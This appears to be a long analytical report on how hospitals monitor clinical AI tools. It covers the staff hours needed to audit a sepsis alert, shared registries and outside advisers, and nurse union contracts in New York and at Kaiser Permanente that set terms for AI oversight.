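The audit took an average of 115 hours of staff time in each of three settings (primary care, cancer wards and general medicine), spread over eight to ten months. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* gives 115 hours as the time needed to audit both models, but the hours for the three settings add up to 344. Processing and analysing the data took 48 of the 115 hours, while the doctors' answers took only about seven. Lu and colleagues thought they could repeat the audit in 75 hours, because they would not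 have to write and revise the code again.

A routine check of one alert should take less. Suppose a small hospital has 400 adult stays a quarter and a sepsis alert that performs as Epic's first version did at Michigan. About 28 patients would have sepsis. The alert would flag 72 patients, nine of them with sepsis, and miss the other 19. To check it, a nurse would read 91 records, covering the 72 flagged patients and the 19 missed ones, whom the hospital would find through its billing codes. The reading time below comes from *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, in which clinicians needed a median of 9.4 minutes to extract data from a patient's record by hand. Sepsis records may take more or less time.

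| Task | Hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IT extracts the alerts and the list of stays | 2 | Stanford needed 1 hour for Epic's scores; the rest is assumed |
| A nurse reads 91 records | 14 | 9.4 minutes each |
| A doctor rereads 18 of them | 3 | Same rate; rereading one in five is assumed |
| Someone calculates and writes up the results | 6 | Assumed |
| Four people meet for half an hour | 2 | Assumed |
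| IT and a nurse manager make any changes | 3 | Assumed |
| Total | 30 | |

Four such checks take 120 hours a year, or three working weeks for one person. A hospital with ten tools would need 1,200 hours, more than half of a full-time job. These figures exclude the work of designing the first check. Billing codes would also miss some cases of sepsis, as Singh pointed out in the dispute over Epic's model.

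For a hospital with no data analyst, getting a usable list of alerts out of the EHR is harder than analysing it. Once a nurse has the list, she can use a spreadsheet to count how many alerts were right and how many cases the alert missed. At Stanford, an employee with special access had to extract Epic's predictions, and half of the ten clinicians and programme leads surveyed afterwards named lack of access to data as a barrier to routine audits. A small hospital may have to ask its vendor for the list, and so rely on the company whose product it is checking.

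Someone also has to pay for the nurse's 14 hours. Hospitals that report their sepsis care to Medicare already have staff who read some of these records, and those staff could also note whether the alert fired. AI software could speed up the reading, although the hospital would then have to check that tool too. In the bowel disease study, clinicians with AI assistance needed 3.6 minutes per record, which would cut the quarterly total from 30 hours to about 20.

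The result would still be imprecise. If the alert catches nine of 28 cases in a quarter, its measured detection rate is 32%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 51%. The hospital couldn't tell from quarter to quarter whether the alert had become worse. After a year, with 36 of 112 cases caught, the range would still be 24% to 41%. Even a small hospital that could afford an analyst would therefore have reason to combine its results with those of other hospitals. On its own, it can at least count its alerts each week, which takes minutes.

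Wang and Wang describe how monitoring caught a problem with an AI note writer at UW Health. After somebody changed a template, the accuracy of the diagnosis codes in the tool's notes fell from 79% to 35%. Staff who reviewed its results every week found the decline, redesigned the template and retrained users. A hospital that bought the same monitoring software but set aside no time for repairs would have gained little.

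Small hospitals seem to budget less for AI governance, even in proportion to their size. In a survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market research firm Black Book Research, described by the Advisory Board (2025), small hospitals planned to spend a median of 2.3% of their IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance in 2026, compared with 6.8% at large health systems. The sample is small and the budget category is vague, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference is consistent with the federal figures.

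### Borrowing experts and pooling results

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each AI tool. It adds that most health systems do not yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. A small hospital can usually find a clinical lead among its own staff, but it most needs outside help to fill the data scientist's role.

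The Health AI Partnership, based at Duke, tries to provide that kind of expertise. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* describes its pilot of a "hub-and-spoke" network, which connects health care providers with technical, regulatory and legal help from vendors, law firms and better-equipped providers. The network follows the model of earlier federal support for rural and underserved areas, in which centres of excellence helped providers adopt EHRs and telehealth.

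Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* describes one participant, an Arizona community health centre that serves patients outside hospital. One worry there was that staff would use AI on their own if the organisation set no rules. Cortes, a staff member, attended the partnership's free webinars and met Mark Sendak, who co-leads the partnership and helped develop Duke's Sepsis Watch. Sendak encouraged her to apply to the partnership's new practice network, for which it chose five organisations.

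Five organisations are enough to show what kind of help small providers ask for, but not whether that help makes their tools safer. They are also unlikely to be typical, because they had someone with time to attend webinars and write an application. The webinars are free, but a hospital where nobody can leave the ward for an hour may never hear of the network. Local staff are still needed for the quarterly checks after the advisers have helped to write a policy or test a tool.

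Training has the same limit. The Coalition for Health AI, which develops guidance on health AI, is working with the national association of community health centres on a curriculum called "AI in Healthcare for the Safety Net", according to Healthcare Dive. A course could teach a nurse how to run the check described above, but it would not give her the 14 hours. Money is short too. In an earlier survey, more than 60% of community health centres said they struggled even with the cost of maintaining a telehealth platform. The coalition's guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, could have more influence on executives because they care about accreditation, but guidance to monitor AI tools helps only if the hospital can find someone to do it.

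Registries such as the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI collect results from many hospitals. The college also has a programme for imaging departments, ARCH-AI. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025) argues that the association's network of hospitals, which already send it data on quality of care, could help develop and test ways of using AI responsibly. The charity is making the case for its own role, but the idea is sensible. A hospital whose staff already enter data about stroke patients could add the AI's result for far less than the cost of a separate audit.

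Pooling would also help with small numbers. Ten hospitals like the one in the example would see 280 sepsis cases in a quarter, enough to measure the alert's overall detection rate to within about five or six percentage points. Even if the average were good, the alert could work badly at one hospital, for instance a rural one with mostly older patients. The registry could warn all the hospitals when a vendor's update goes wrong, but each would still have to look for faults specific to its own site.

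Automatic monitoring might reduce the labour further. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) proposes a system that estimates the uncertainty of each result from a radiology tool, and demonstrates it on software that looks for brain bleeds. A small department could then recheck the most uncertain results first. Experts who spoke to KFF Health News also suggested using AI to monitor AI, with a human specialist watching both, but acknowledged that this would cost hospitals even more. Such a system would suit a registry or a large health system better than a hospital with 25 beds.

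### Outside experts or the vendor's word

Outside help could weaken clinician-led oversight. An adviser at Duke sees a hospital's figures but not its patients, and may recommend a threshold that suits a teaching hospital with a rapid response team. If a registry sends a reassuring report every quarter, local doctors and nurses may stop looking for faults themselves. A small hospital that joins a health system gets more checks, as the survey shows, but its clinicians may have to persuade a committee in another city to change an alert.

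Many small hospitals are not doing the work that outsiders would take over, which weakens this objection. Among independent hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, only 41% had tested most of their models for accuracy. Most independents with predictive AI (82%) used models from their EHR vendor. Only 23% had built any of their own, compared with 55% of hospitals in health systems. Without outside help, many independents would in practice have to rely on the vendor's claims.

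Trusting the vendor is risky even if the company is honest, as the dispute over Epic's first sepsis model showed. In the Black Book survey, 80% of hospital leaders said it was difficult to verify vendors' claims about AI without formal governance. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that committees review new AI products but not AI that switches on inside existing business software. A small hospital without a committee is even less likely to notice such AI.

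An outside body has more reason than the vendor to report bad results, provided that vendors do not pay for it. It can also compare hospitals, which no single hospital can do. But it cannot judge how much a fault matters on a particular ward. Suppose a registry finds that a hospital's sepsis alert is right one time in eight, and reports no problem because that is normal for the product. A large hospital with a nurse assigned to the alerts may be able to manage that. On a ward with two nurses at night, seven unnecessary checks for every real case might take them away from patients who need them more, and the nurses would be right to complain.

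Small hospitals may have an advantage here because they have fewer layers of management between ward staff and senior leaders. A night nurse in a 25-bed hospital may well know the chief nurse personally. But if the vendor or a parent company controls the alert's settings, the chief nurse can approve a change but must wait for them to make it.

When a hospital signs the contract for a tool or joins a monitoring service, it can name the clinician who receives the results, require the vendor to supply a list of alerts on request, and set a deadline for the vendor to switch the tool off if that clinician asks. An independent hospital has little bargaining power with a large EHR company, so it may not get all of these terms alone. Hospitals that already share a registry or an adviser could ask for them together.

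## Union contracts in New York and at Kaiser Permanente

Unionised clinicians can negotiate AI oversight into their contract with a hospital, much as the hospital can with an AI vendor. American unions did this in two very different ways in 2025 and 2026. Nurses in New York City went on strike and won clauses that they can enforce through formal complaints. At Kaiser Permanente, an insurer and hospital group in California and several other states, unions and managers agreed to plan for AI together but made few promises that either side could enforce.

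Clinicians at most of the other hospitals depended on executives being willing to listen to them. A union contract binds a hospital until it expires, even if the executives who signed it leave or lose interest.

### The New York strike

About 15,000 nurses walked out on 12 January 2026 at three private hospital systems, Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian, according to *After 41 Days, Historic Nurse Strike Ends* (2026) by their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA). The nurses wanted more staff, higher pay and secure health benefits, but AI was also an issue. Gothamist's *Striking NYC nurses reach tentative contract agreements at Mt. Sinai and Montefiore* reports that nurses were alarmed by how quickly hospitals were adopting it and feared it would introduce errors.

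NYSNA belongs to National Nurses United, which criticised hospital AI earlier and more forcefully than most American unions. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, traces this opposition to members' experience with electronic health records. Kaiser's Californian hospitals introduced an electronic records system with Epic in 2004, and members came to distrust software that made decisions otherwise left to staff, such as when to discharge a patient.

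Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* summarises a survey of 2,300 members that National Nurses United published in 2024. Of the respondents, 60% did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI, 48% said automated reports often failed to match their own assessments, and 29% said they could not override the software with their clinical judgement. The union campaigns on AI and surveyed its own members, so these figures may overstate discontent among American nurses generally. The 29% figure is probably the most informative, because nurses can see for themselves whether the software or a hospital rule lets them override a result.

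The strike ended in two stages. About 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified new three-year contracts on 11 February (Marcelo and Peltz, 2026, *New York nurses union wins 12% raise, AI safeguards*). Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected a similar proposal and stayed on strike for the full 41 days, until they ratified a contract on 21 February. Hospitals had called the union's demands unreasonable and exorbitant. NYSNA says contracts at 12 private hospitals, covering more than 20,000 nurses, now include safeguards against AI for the first time. Several of the 12 settled without a strike.

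### What the clauses let nurses do

At Montefiore, nurses may use their clinical judgement to override AI decisions about patient care, according to Gothamist, which had a copy of the tentative agreement. The NewYork-Presbyterian contract likewise lets a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation use clinical judgement, according to *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* (Schreiber, 2026). That article appeared on the World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to NYSNA's leaders and had no reason to make the deal look good.

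A clause like this could have helped the UC Davis nurse who said she needed a doctor's approval to depart from a sepsis alert. But it might not protect every override. The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026) describes the Montefiore clause as a ban on requiring AI that overrides "reasonable" clinical decisions. If the hospital thought an override unreasonable, it could try to discipline the nurse, who would then have to defend the decision through the union. Overriding an alert also does not change the alert itself.

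A right to override an AI alert is a poor substitute for a right to report problems with it, because a nurse who wants the alert changed has to complain, possibly to the manager who chose it. Neither Gothamist's account of the Montefiore agreement nor Schreiber's of the NewYork-Presbyterian contract mentions a right to raise concerns about AI without reprisal. General contract rules on discipline might protect a nurse from dismissal for complaining, but they offer less protection against subtler penalties, such as a run of unpopular shifts.

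Another clause in the NewYork-Presbyterian contract deals with job losses. If AI "directly causes a diminishment in the current levels of employees", managers and the union must "meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts". Schreiber objects that this gives nurses discussions but no concrete protection for their jobs. The objection is fair, since the hospital could hear the union out and still make the cuts. The union would still have a chance to see the plan and propose another.

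Montefiore's clause is broader. *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the hospital must also meet the union if AI interferes with or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients. Nurses could use this provision against a tool that had not eliminated any jobs, such as an alert that kept calling them away from sicker patients. They could also use it to raise a pattern of failures, which the right to override does not let them do.

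These rights mostly apply after a hospital has introduced a tool, but some contracts involve nurses earlier. Mount Sinai must notify the union before it introduces technology that affects nursing practice. Before the strike, nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital had won the right to review AI before the hospital introduces it. Pat Kane, NYSNA's executive director, called this a first for nurses' contracts in New York State. Kane does not say whether the nurses can reject a tool. Even without a veto, they could point out a problem while the hospital could still choose another product.

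Mission Hospital's 2024 contract in North Carolina seems to go further, stopping the hospital from using AI without the union's approval, according to National Nurses United. The hospital did not respond to Healthcare Brew's request for comment. If the union's description is right, the nurses there have more formal power than most of the hospital committees that review AI. The approval requirement may be difficult to enforce when a vendor adds AI to existing software without the union knowing.

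### Twelve jobs at Montefiore

The Montefiore contract was soon tested. Twelve of the hospital's nurses worked in utilisation review, which means using patients' records to show insurers that treatment is medically necessary, so that they will pay for it. When the nurses returned from the strike in February 2026, they had to start using a tool from the company Datavant to send information to insurers. Prism's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* (2026) reports that they thought the tool was meant to clear the backlog from the strike. Managers told them to keep using it after the number of cases returned to normal.

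On 28 May, Montefiore wrote to all 12 nurses that it would eliminate their positions in 45 days, according to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*. The jobs ended on 12 July. NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) says that the hospital was replacing the nurses with AI-powered software and had broken the union contract. The union filed a grievance, a formal complaint, arguing that Montefiore should have met with it to discuss ways to avoid the job losses before sending the letters.

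Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading". A spokesperson described the tool as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process" but did not tell Prism whether it used AI. One nurse told the Bronx Times that managers had said Datavant was not AI, although the company calls itself an AI platform on its website. By December, according to Hughes, executives were saying they did not know exactly which technology Datavant used for the work, which might mean the AI clause did not apply.

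Under the wording Hughes quotes, the union would probably have to show that Datavant's tool is AI and that it caused the reduction in staff, and both could be hard to prove. Ajita Mathew, a Montefiore nurse, said managers had told staff that "someone" would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart and send them to the insurer. If a clerk does this with ordinary software, the hospital has replaced nurses with cheaper labour and a contractor. The AI clause might not cover that, even though patients would lose the nurses' judgement either way.

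The hospital's description of the tool as nonclinical is also debatable. Utilisation review can affect whether a patient receives the treatment a doctor recommends, although it does not decide the recommendation. If a record sent to an insurer omits the complication that made an operation necessary, the insurer may refuse to pay, and the patient may not get the operation. Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12, said that most of the department's cases were complex and did not fit a template. Nobody has published figures on whether insurers have refused more claims since the nurses left.

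The executives' answer is worrying for oversight because a hospital that does not know whether a contractor uses AI on its patients' records cannot have tested that AI. If the answer succeeds as a defence, hospitals could also have a reason not to ask. A future contract could require the hospital to find out what technology its contractors use and tell the union before signing with them. Requiring a meeting for outsourcing as well as for AI would also avoid the argument over definitions.

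The clause on clinical judgement does not help here, because it protects a nurse who disagrees with a tool, but the hospital has removed the nurses who did this work. Shuler asked Montefiore to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review", which would have been an oversight procedure. The hospital could have agreed and still employed fewer than 12 nurses.

The union has since filed a second grievance because it suspects that managers are doing work that Datavant was supposed to take over and that the contract reserves for union members. This claim does not depend on whether Datavant uses AI, so the union may find it easier to prove. The Rupture Brief had found no reported ruling on either grievance by 8 December 2026, nearly five months after the jobs ended. The nurses can use their seniority to claim other posts in the hospital, but some are retiring instead, so the department may have lost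 some of its experience even if the union wins.

New York nurses have had more success in enforcing the numerical staffing standards in their contracts. In February 2026 an arbitrator awarded nearly $400,000 to nurses at a NewYork-Presbyterian children's hospital for working short-staffed in 2023 and 2024. The hospital appealed and withheld the money, according to Schreiber. In July a court upheld a $275,000 understaffing award against NewYork-Presbyterian, according to Human Resources Director's *Court affirms $275,000 nurse understaffing award against New York-Presbyterian* (2026). These cases took a long time too, but an arbitrator could compare the number of nurses on a shift with the number the contract required. It is much harder to decide whether AI "caused" a loss of staff, or what a nurse should receive because a meeting did not take place.

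Clauses on AI and clinical judgement are spreading. NYSNA announced one at NewYork-Presbyterian's Brooklyn Methodist Hospital in August 2026. The same contract stops the hospital from rejecting arbitrators, a tactic that the union says causes long delays in grievances. For nurses with a complaint about AI, that change could matter as much as the AI clause, because the clause would be of little use if it took two years to enforce.

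### Kaiser's task force and unit teams

*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes an agreement between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 nurses, technicians, other professionals and service workers there. Kaiser and its unions have had a formal partnership since 1997, which they formed to try to end years of strikes and hostility. Many of the Alliance's members have no clinical licence, so a nurses' contract like those in New York would not cover them.

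Between May and August 2025, a separate group of 17 union representatives and 17 managers met six times, for two or three days each time, to discuss AI. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains what it needs and why before anyone argues over terms. The main results were a national task force and a bigger role for Kaiser's unit-based teams, which meet regularly to improve the work of their own departments. More than 3,500 of these teams already existed.

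| | National task force | Unit-based teams |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five from labour and five from management | Front-line staff and managers from one department, often with doctors or dentists |
| Scope | Technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's regional markets | The department's own work |
| Powers | Hear about planned tools, consult experts, help to solve problems during a rollout, recommend changes, guide training | Identify problems, suggest uses for AI, share ideas through a company database |
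| No stated power to | Block a purchase, control a budget or suspend a tool | Test, change or stop a tool, or make the task force respond |

The task force has equal numbers from labour and management, but it only makes recommendations, so labour has less control than it seems to. Its influence will depend largely on who the five managers are. Under the agreement, its core members should include senior leaders from labour and operations, and executives with experience in technology. Kochan and colleagues want the executives who decide which products to buy to take part. Few of them attended the 2025 talks, which left some union members wondering who made the decisions.

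The task force does not normally review tools used in only one region. Either side can propose another large project, but the task force has to agree to review it. A hospital in one region could therefore introduce a poor alert without the task force discussing it. The local union could still rely on its own contract, because under the agreement task force discussions do not replace local notice and bargaining over the effects of a change.

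The unit-based teams are much closer to the patients. A team that includes nurses, a manager and a doctor could notice within a week that an alert was firing for the wrong patients. But under the agreement, the teams mainly look for problems that technology might solve, and there is little in it about problems that technology has caused. The outcomes expected of the teams include finding and spreading new ideas faster, but the agreement does not require anyone to investigate when a team reports a failing tool.

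The teams also have no settled way to report to the task force. Kaiser and the Alliance considered connecting them through their regional partnership councils, but participants thought the councils were already overloaded and worked too differently between regions. The agreement made the councils responsible for assigning some of the work by April 2026 and left the wider question of coordination to the task force. If each of the more than 3,500 teams sent just one report a year, the task force would receive about ten a day, including weekends. Ten task force members with other jobs could not read them all, so somebody would have to sort them first.

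The study's account of the talks is detailed, but its lead author, Thomas Kochan, advised both sides at the start and so was not a neutral observer. In late 2024 he presented ideas on worker involvement in AI to the Alliance's leaders, and then to a joint committee of managers and union leaders. He suggested that they set up a special group to negotiate on AI and use interest-based bargaining, and they did both. The final agreement also drew on his framework for involving workers, from defining the problem to helping those whose jobs change.

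From the start of the formal talks, the researchers were supposed to observe without advising, although Kochan repeated his presentation to the group at both sides' request. Kaiser and the Alliance could read a draft of the study and suggest changes before publication. The researchers sat in on some of the unions' private meetings but none of management's. These are good reasons to be cautious about the study's praise for a "landmark" agreement. But the study reports the agreement's gaps frankly and includes the full text.

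### Arguments over "inception", "override" and an inventory

The longest disagreement was over when workers should become involved. The unions said "at inception", meaning when someone first defines a problem and considers how to solve it. If patients on a ward keep falling, for instance, nurses may think the cause is too few staff at night. They can say so while the hospital is still discussing falls, but once it has bought a model that predicts them, the discussion is about where to send the alerts.

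Managers often agreed with the principle, but some thought the start of planning for implementation was the earliest realistic point to involve the unions. They most often argued that AI was changing quickly and that slow decisions could harm patients and leave Kaiser behind its competitors. They also said that many technology decisions involved confidential or financial information, or needed specialist knowledge. Kaiser's regions and units make many of their own purchases, so there was often no single point at which to involve the unions.

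The unions replied that involving them late also caused delay. Members said that Kaiser had bought or introduced some tools before staff could comment, and had asked for their views on others but not used them. Both sides accepted that moving too quickly without workers could lead to expensive changes later. The confidentiality argument also seems weak for the earliest stage, because discussing why patients fall need not reveal a vendor's prices. Decentralised buying is a more serious obstacle, because a promise made at headquarters has little effect if a regional manager can start a pilot without telling anyone.

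One manager also had a legal worry that a contractual promise might produce a stream of grievances, because ideas and pilots can begin almost anywhere and nobody could say exactly when "inception" was. That is a reasonable objection to the word, but the parties could have chosen an event that is easier to identify, such as a request for money or a first meeting with a vendor. Instead, they agreed that Kaiser would take account of employees' views during a technology's life, which "may include" the identification of problems. A union would find it very hard to prove that Kaiser had broken that promise.

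The word "override" caused trouble for another reason. Managers pointed out that the law already requires licensed professionals to make clinical decisions and holds them accountable, implying that a licence guaranteed that a human could overrule an algorithm. Union members asked about staff without licences, who may also have good grounds to disagree with a tool. A receptionist who has known a patient for years might see that scheduling software has booked an appointment the patient cannot get to.

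The managers' argument is not convincing even for licensed staff. The UC Davis nurse had a licence, and by her account she still risked discipline if she overrode an alert and was wrong. A licence makes a nurse answerable for a decision but does not guarantee that the hospital will let her make it. The final text does not use the word "override" and says instead that AI should support "clinical judgment and professional practice", and that people should be able to check its results and step in "as appropriate". The phrase "professional practice" was meant to cover staff who are not clinicians. Montefiore's clause is clearer for a nurse facing an unhelpful alert.

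The unions also asked repeatedly for an inventory of the AI that Kaiser already used, including AI built into other products. Managers answered that this might not be feasible. Kochan and colleagues thought the answer reflected Kaiser's decentralised buying, and perhaps the shortage of IT specialists in the room. Duke's register of clinical algorithms shows that a large health system can at least require an inventory, but Kaiser has more than 240,000 employees in several states, so a complete one would take far more work.

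Despite that difficulty, a list is worth starting, because Kaiser's managers cannot identify unmonitored AI tools if they do not know which tools their regions use. The task force could begin with AI used in two or more markets, since it already has to discuss new projects of that kind. The agreement also lets it discuss technology that Kaiser currently uses, so the unions could ask again for the list, but the agreement does not require managers to produce it.

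### Enforceable rights compared with joint planning

Suppose Montefiore and Kaiser each introduced the same fall-prediction tool, and it sent nurses so many false alarms that they began to miss real ones. At Montefiore, a nurse could act on her own judgement about each patient. The union could demand a meeting by arguing that the tool was undermining care, and file a grievance if the hospital refused. At Kaiser, a nurse could report the false alarms at her unit's next meeting, and the team could record the problem. If the tool ran in several markets, the task force could ask for an explanation and recommend a higher threshold for alarms.

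Kaiser's arrangement seems more likely to produce a better tool, if managers cooperate, because people who understand the software would discuss the threshold with people who have to answer the alarms. A grievance is a clumsy way to adjust a threshold. The dispute becomes about whether the hospital broke its contract, and an arbitrator has no particular skill in judging how many false alarms a ward can tolerate.

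If managers don't cooperate, the New York nurses are in a stronger position than Kaiser's task force. The nurses can ask someone outside the hospital to enforce a duty, while the task force can only repeat its recommendation. Kochan and colleagues acknowledge that the statement of values at the start of Kaiser's agreement sets no clear, enforceable limits on AI. One of the few definite duties it places on Kaiser is to tell the union about new AI that monitors workers' productivity or performance, and any dispute over that goes through the local contracts.

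Neither arrangement lets nurses switch off the falls tool, whereas the committee at Michigan Medicine was able to pause the hospital's sepsis alerts within weeks. A contract could combine the two approaches by letting a joint group of nurses, doctors and technical staff suspend a tool briefly while the hospital investigates. The contract would need to specify who does the tool's work while it is off. If managers refused to suspend the tool, an arbitrator would then have a simple question to answer.

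Joint planning also depends on labour relations, which can deteriorate quickly. Kaiser's pay talks went so badly that the Alliance's unions held a five-day strike in October 2025, and one of them held a four-week strike early in 2026. In February 2026 Kaiser stopped negotiating with the Alliance nationally and dealt with each local union separately. Both sides kept the AI agreement as an addendum to every local contract, which suggests that they valued it. But they also had to promise further talks on how to "reconstitute" the wider partnership, which the task force and the teams rely on.

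There are no results yet on whether Kaiser's agreement has made AI safer or better. Kaiser and the Alliance were to set up the task force within 120 days of ratification, which followed the local deals of March 2026. The study, published that July, described the launch as still to come. It is therefore evidence that a large employer and its unions could agree on a process, but not that the process has stopped or improved any tool. Under the agreement, the task force is to develop ways of assessing its own effectiveness. A useful assessment would count the recommendations managers accepted and the tools that changed as a result, as well as the meetings held and the staff trained.

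The evidence from New York is also limited, as no source reports how often nurses have used the right to override AI or whether any patient benefited. The dispute at Montefiore tests the duty to meet over job losses more than oversight at the bedside. But it has exposed a weakness in the contract wording that other unions can correct before they sign.

### Job protection and patient safety

A critic could say that unions are the wrong bodies to oversee clinical AI because they also exist to protect their members' jobs. A union would have a strong reason to oppose a tool that reduced both errors and the number of nurses a hospital needs. Bargaining also mixes AI with matters unrelated to whether it works. Negotiators might accept a weaker clause on testing in return for a higher raise, and the patients who would bear the risk take no part in the negotiations.

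The unions' statements give this objection some support. Kane writes that technology can never replace the expertise of a nurse at the bedside, which prejudges a question that hospitals should test task by task. In the Montefiore dispute, NYSNA combined its claims about lost jobs and clinical judgement with a warning that Datavant was connected to Palantir, a contractor for the US immigration authorities. The Bronx Times could not confirm a direct connection, and the hospital said the program had no connection with Palantir. The privacy of patients' records matters, but a charge like this makes it harder for an outsider to judge the separate claim that complicated cases will go wrong.

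Hospitals have a financial interest as well. Mills Rodrigo mentions a virtual nurse promoted by Nvidia and Hippocratic AI that costs $9 an hour to run, compared with roughly $40 for a registered nurse. An executive who could save that difference has a reason to believe the product is safe. If an interest in the outcome disqualified people from overseeing AI, it would disqualify most managers too. Oversight therefore has to rely on people who have such interests, and it works better when their interests differ.

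Limits on staff cuts can also serve partly as a safeguard on AI tools, because a nurse with too many patients may not have time to check a doubtful alert. Joe-Ann Fergus of the Massachusetts Nurses Association told Prism that newer clinicians who rely on AI early risk losing skills, or never acquiring them, and that nobody will be able to read the scans when the system goes down. This is a union leader's prediction, made during a contract dispute, but Mission Hospital did work without power for several days during Hurricane Helene, with clinicians keeping records on paper.

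Asking whether a demand would still make sense if every job were safe can help separate clinical oversight from job protection. Nurses would still have good reason to want notice of new tools, the right to override them and protection when they report faults, but much less reason to want a meeting about staff numbers. Shuler's request for a licensed nurse on the final review would also still make sense, although it would have preserved some jobs. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) quotes her as saying "We're not against technology" and objecting to "new tech without evidence".

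An earlier agreement protects Kaiser's workers against layoffs when the company restructures or introduces technology, so the AI group spent little time on job security and could concentrate on how to choose and introduce tools. Staff are probably more willing to suggest uses for AI, and to report honestly on how well it works, when they won't lose their jobs if it works well. At Montefiore, nurses had a right to compete for other posts, but their department could still close.

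Montefiore could settle part of the dispute by publishing how often insurers refused to pay, and how often it won on appeal, for complicated and simple cases before and after July 2026. The earlier figures would need to come from 2025, because the backlog makes the months around the strike a poor baseline. If refusals rose mainly among complicated cases, that would support the nurses' prediction. If they did not, the union could still complain about the missing meeting, but its claim that patients had suffered would be weaker.
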